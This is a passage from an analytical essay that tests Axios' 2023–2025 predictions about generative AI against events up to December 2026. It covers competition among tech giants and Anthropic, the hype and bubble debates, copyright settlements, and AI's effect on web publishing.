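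Microsoft is harder to fit into the comparison. Thompson found that Bing had gained little ground from AI and that startups had surpassed Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. In June 2025 Microsoft's cloud was still the only one besides OpenAI's own service to sell access to OpenAI's models. By April 2026 Amazon was selling access too, and by December OpenAI had expanded its dealings with Amazon further. Owning the default was evidently not enough when customers thought another product was better. By the logic of the browser wars, Microsoft should have won easily, because it had backed the first mover, OpenAI, and put its technology in products that offices already used.

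Anthropic is the main problem for Axios' view that the giants would win. It was not on the April 2023 list, although it already existed. In November 2026 it raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, at a valuation Landymore puts at $1.5 trillion. By 4 December its shares were trading 45% above the offer price. It grew mainly by selling to businesses, especially programmers, a market where owning a phone system or a popular website helps less.

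The tech giants have still profited from Anthropic's rise. Amazon and Google both invested in it and supply it with computing power, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.71 billion in the third quarter. Axios' claim was much more accurate about who would be paid than about who would build the best models.

### When a new winner could appear

It is too early in 2026 to judge Rosenberg's suggestion that the eventual winner might not yet have been founded. Google was founded in September 1998, three years and nine months after Navigator's release. The same interval after ChatGPT's launch ends around September 2026, so an equivalent company would be just starting and almost unknown. Chrome arrived nearly 14 years after Navigator, which corresponds to the second half of 2036, and 13 years after Netscape's share offering. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so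 counting from a share offering would push the date to about 2040.

Companies started after ChatGPT offer only a little evidence. xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, both founded in 2023, built models good enough for Rosenberg to list them among the contenders in 2025, but neither was leading in late 2026. Their example shows that newcomers could still enter the market after ChatGPT, at least with a rich backer. Rising costs may make this harder for later newcomers.

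Rosenberg also added a condition in brackets, "assuming there is only one" winner. Most people use one browser at a time, but banks told Axios in April 2026 that they wanted to offer their employees several AI models, and many in the industry were betting that several laboratories would prosper. If they do, there may never be a single winner against which to judge Rosenberg's prediction. A fair test would be whether the most widely used AI assistant in 2036 comes from a company founded after February 2025. If it still comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the browser wars will have been a poor comparison on this point.

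## Hype, usefulness and postponed harms

Axios also published many doubts about whether generative AI was worth the money and attention. At different times its writers complained that companies were calling everything "AI", that the technology had no clear use, and that investors were paying too much. Each complaint can be right while the others are wrong. For example, one company may call its bird feeder "AI" while another company's program writes good code, and investors may still overpay for the second company.

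### Web3 and the metaverse

In January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's release, Axios' *Generative AI's hype explosion* compared the new boom with the metaverse and Web3, a proposed version of the web built on blockchains. It is unclear who wrote the article. Axios noted that many observers expected a shift as big as the smartphone or the web, but that investors had recently been just as excited about the metaverse and Web3, which were now faltering.

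Most of the evidence concerned excitement and money. CES, the annual electronics trade show, listed 579 exhibitors under artificial intelligence, more than twice as many as under the metaverse, cryptocurrency and blockchain combined. Their products included baby bassinets, ovens and bird feeders. Venture capitalists had invested over $2 billion in generative AI in 2022, and some people were already calling the boom a bubble. Two months later, Axios' *Metaverse funding plummets as investors favor generative AI* (2023) reported that metaverse and Web3 companies had raised $586.7 million so far that year, compared with nearly $2 billion by the same date in 2022.

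These figures are a fair reason to distrust investors' enthusiasm, but they are weak evidence about the technology, because investors who chase every novelty will also chase the good ones. A better test appears in the January article, which said that a platform shift takes off only when a leap in the tools meets "irresistible real-world applications" and excited users.

Axios also warned that the cycle from hype to bust was getting faster. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, and metaverse funding had collapsed within a year and a half. AI has not followed that pattern. Four years after ChatGPT's release, investors were still willing to buy $81 billion of Anthropic's shares.

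### What counts as AI

Rosenberg discussed the use of "AI" as a label in Axios' *In tech, everything is labeled "AI" now*, published on 20 June 2023. Paul McCartney had just told the BBC that AI was helping to produce a new Beatles song with John Lennon's voice. Rosenberg pointed out that Lennon had sung the words himself on a poor-quality demo in the 1970s, and that software had only separated his voice from the noise. He wrote that such tools had become far more efficient but were not fundamentally different from older ones like Photoshop's "magic wand", which isolates an object from its background.

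Rosenberg argued that the meaning of "artificial intelligence" had changed. Researchers in the 1950s used the term for the goal of reproducing human reasoning in a machine, and for decades they tried to reach it by describing the world to computers in painstaking detail. Progress was slow and funding repeatedly dried up. Then neural networks, which find patterns in huge amounts of disorganized data, began to work, and "AI" came to mean efficient pattern matching on a large scale. That definition also covers Google's search engine and the iPhone's face recognition. He concluded that most of Silicon Valley's new AI products were refinements of technology people had used for years.

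The magic wand is a poor example, given the shift Rosenberg went on to describe from hand-written rules to systems that learn from data. The wand follows a programmer's rule to select neighboring pixels of similar color, while a modern voice extractor learns from many recordings what voices sound like.

The label was also loose long before neural networks succeeded. Axios' *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019) complained that it covered everything from the latest systems to the "expert systems" of the 1970s, and that chief executives were demanding AI whether or not their companies needed it. The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term was marketing from its first use, in a 1955 proposal by researchers who needed one name for diverse problems and wanted to appeal to a funder. If so, the term never had a strict meaning for companies to dilute, but they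 could still profit from its loose one. Widder and Hicks, in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, recall that some companies added "AI" to their names to raise their share prices.

Rosenberg's sharper criticism was that AI's promoters described it as a leap into unknown territory with unfathomable risks, yet defined it so broadly that almost any large statistical program qualified. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, likewise identifies talk of an apocalypse or a quasi-religious calling as one of the building blocks of the hype around chatbots. Another is "the battle", a spectacle of competition among tech giants, which Axios helped to create by describing that competition in terms of races and wars.

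Rosenberg gave a single sentence to AI's defenders, who argue that the brain basically matches patterns too, so computers will inevitably converge on human abilities as they improve. Their argument exposes a gap in his, because we can't infer how much a program can do from the fact that it matches patterns. But it also doesn't follow that this convergence is inevitable, because two systems that work on the same principle can end up with different abilities.

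By 2026 pattern matching had advanced much further than the word "refinement" suggests. In early November a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). The problem had long been open and nobody had solved it before, so the system cannot have copied the answer. If this still counts as pattern matching, the term no longer implies much of a limit on what AI can do.

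Leading models do not seem to be converging on human abilities, because they also fail at things people find easy. Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. The best five answered at least 96% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

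However, Rosenberg's conclusion was about most products, including ones such as AI-labeled bassinets that cannot prove theorems. He was probably right about what companies were selling in 2023, but it was a mistake to judge the technology's potential by those products.

### Beaver hats and a hundred billion dollars

By spring 2024, the doubts had moved from the label to the technology's uses. In March, Axios' *Chatbot letdown* (2024) described a "trough of disillusionment" over errors, copyright and cost. On 4 April, Rosenberg reported in Axios that Amazon was dropping checkout-free technology from its grocery stores. He treated this as a setback for both AI's cheerleaders and its doomsayers.

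Axios followed with *Generative AI is still a solution in search of a problem* on 24 April. It argued that the industry was struggling to explain why everyone should use these tools, and that the usual reason, that everyone soon would be using them, was circular. It quoted other people for the stronger criticisms.

Technology historian Margaret O'Mara compared AI to the beaver trade. In the 19th century, demand for men's hats supported a vast trapping business until beavers were nearly extinct. Hatmakers then switched to silk, which they could have used all along. O'Mara said that companies with enormous resources were building powerful models because they could, and that the market was growing to meet them without anyone asking whether every use needed the technology.

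Beaver hats had some use, but something else would have worked as well, so the fair question about a chatbot is whether it beats the alternative. The beaver trade lasted for decades, so the comparison gives no reason to expect the AI boom to collapse early.

In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, Molly White, a software engineer and well-known critic of cryptocurrency, found ChatGPT better than Google for finding a word on the tip of her tongue, but could usually manage with Google. For proofreading, she found that ordinary tools also worked well and did not invent errors. She found a much stronger case for using AI in coding, although she likened the tools overall to "an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern". She concluded that nobody could build "a hundred-billion-dollar industry" on a technology that was only "kind of useful" and perhaps raised productivity slightly.

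Axios presented White's argument as a forecast of a giant let-down. Her main objection was moral, so higher revenue would not answer it. She thought the benefits were small compared with the harms, which included electricity use, low pay for the workers who label training data, and the use of AI for harassment.

But it failed as a forecast in little more than two years. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd counted $100 billion in annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic alone by July 2026. White did not specify how she would measure an industry, but revenue is a stricter measure than company valuations, and these two companies reached her figure.

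One reason is that the tools improved. White found that GitHub's Copilot was good at short functions but could not design a project. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. Translation keeps much of the existing design, so it is not quite the task White had in mind, but this project was far more than a sloppy intern could do.

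Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but not whether it is worth the money. In June 2026, Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* reported that Uber had capped its employees' AI use after spending a year's budget for the programming tool Claude Code in four months. Amazon employees had been running throwaway tasks to climb an internal ranking of AI use. The consultancy Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found savings well below projections, although most planned to spend more. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". White was wrong about the size of the industry but may still be right about productivity.

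Axios also argued for patience in April 2024. It noted that people had once asked what to do with the PC, the internet and the smartphone, and that it took years to persuade consumers that PCs were good for much besides spreadsheets and games. This is weak evidence, because all three technologies succeeded. People asked the same question about the metaverse and never got a good answer. Axios had better evidence when it found broad agreement that generative AI was useful for writing code, operating other software and summarizing information, as long as users checked the results.

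The phrase "a solution in search of a problem" describes how OpenAI began. Mollman (2023), in *Paul Graham calls A.I. 'the exact opposite...'*, quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that the company had built its technology with no idea who its customers would be. Graham, an investor, rejected the phrase, saying that AI solved more problems than its developers knew existed. He had an interest in the startups he was praising and gave no detailed examples. Still, the phrase is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because OpenAI found customers despite starting with no idea who they would be.

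### The bubble claim

Rosenberg had mentioned a "new bubble" in his June 2023 article on the label. On 24 February 2025, he wrote in Axios that the AI splurge "almost certainly is" a bubble, because investors were funding new companies, such as Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, in a market that already had several strong leaders. He expected many or most of these new companies to fail, but explained that investors kept funding them because an early stake in the next Google can pay for many failures.

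That explanation weakens his argument. In a bubble, investors as a group put in more than the eventual returns justify. If one success pays for nineteen failures, the group has not overpaid. Rosenberg's evidence supports only the weaker claim that the failure rate is high.

Even a bubble would not make the technology worthless. Suppose investors spend $1 trillion on AI and get back $600 billion. They lose $400 billion, but the technology still earns a lot of money, and its users may gain more than the investors lose, especially if competition keeps prices low. The Peak's *Generative AI is in an existential crisis* pointed out in April 2024 that search and e-commerce had helped Google and Amazon survive the dot-com crash. Amazon's customers kept buying books even as its shares lost more than 90% of their value between late 1999 and 2001.

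Falling share prices gave the pessimists some support in 2026. Axios reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 4.2% on a Friday in early June. It recovered to a record in October, then fell 5.5% on 5 November to about 12% below that record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November.

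Some of this reflected doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. But Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), also cited worries about financing and fears that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. A fall in price alone does not prove that the earlier price was too high. Anyone who thought in June that the bubble had burst was at least early. On 4 December the Nasdaq was still roughly a quarter higher than when Rosenberg's February 2025 article appeared.

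The index is a poor test of his claim because he was writing mostly about startups that were not in it. Only returns over many years can show whether he was right. A bubble is quite plausible, but his evidence did not justify "almost certainly".

### Costs put off until later

On 17 February 2023, Axios predicted that the industry would put off dealing with the legal, social and ethical fallout of generative AI, as it had in past platform shifts, because the prospect of controlling a new platform was too tempting.

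An Axios newsletter of 31 January had explained how competition produces this delay. OpenAI had less to lose from a scandal than Google or Meta, and once it released ChatGPT they came under pressure to follow. Similarly, OpenAI had released its image generator Dall-E 2 with safeguards, and a smaller rival, Stable Diffusion, then drew attention away from it with far fewer limits. Axios compared this with social media, where the excitement had come first and the regrets later. The account of competition is more convincing than the comparison, because it explains why a company that wants to be careful may find that it can't be without falling behind its rivals.

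The prediction has held up fairly well on copyright. AI companies trained their models first and argued about permission afterwards. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). That is less than a tenth of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026, so it could afford the delay. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending that November. It is unclear how much the companies owe, though, because two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use.

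### The web that chatbots learn from

Axios' *AI leaves web in the lurch*, published on 2 June 2025, warned that licence fees for old articles would not necessarily pay anyone to write new ones. Axios argued that people had filled the web with useful material because they wanted money or recognition, or to advance a cause. Chatbots and Google's AI summaries now give readers the information without a visit to the page, so the writer loses income and attention. Axios predicted that more of the best new work would go behind paywalls, leaving AI companies with less to train on. It concluded that AI would "cut off its own future" by weakening the incentive to publish.

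There was some evidence for the first part of this argument. Apple's Eddy Cue had testified that searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, the Columbia Journalism Review reported in May 2025. Many publishers had lost traffic, though Google disputed that AI search was responsible. The growth of Google's search business does not settle the dispute, because people can search more and still click less. In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that people were trusting AI more and "not clicking on the footnotes", according to Axios' *As click behavior rapidly switches, open internet pays the price* (2026). Prince has a commercial interest in the issue, because Cloudflare sells websites tools for controlling AI bots.

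The AI companies replied that they had begun paying publishers. OpenAI had signed deals with several, including Axios. The article disclosed that OpenAI could use part of Axios' archive and in return was helping to fund Axios' expansion into four cities and providing some AI tools. Axios said it kept its editorial independence. It doubted that such deals could replace the income from search traffic, and recalled that Facebook had once funded news publishers and then lost interest. The version in that day's newsletter kept the disclosure but left out the point about Facebook.

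The article was critical of OpenAI, so there is no obvious sign that the money softened it. Axios also had an opposing interest, because it was a publisher whose traffic was at risk.

The claim that AI will cut off its own future is harder to support. Models improved greatly in the following eighteen months. A model can practice mathematics and programming without new web pages, using problems whose answers a computer can check, but it cannot learn what happened at yesterday's council meeting that way. The argument is therefore strongest for news, where the damage would reach readers even if it never held back the models.

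Ben Thompson thought AI might bring the web a new source of income. In Stratechery's *The Upheaval Coming for the Internet Economy* (2025), he wrote that advertising suited a web that people read, but that ads don't work on AI agents. He had long argued that tiny payments for individual pages didn't suit people, but he thought they might work when programs did the reading. He added that these payments might even save crypto, which investors had been abandoning for AI in 2023.
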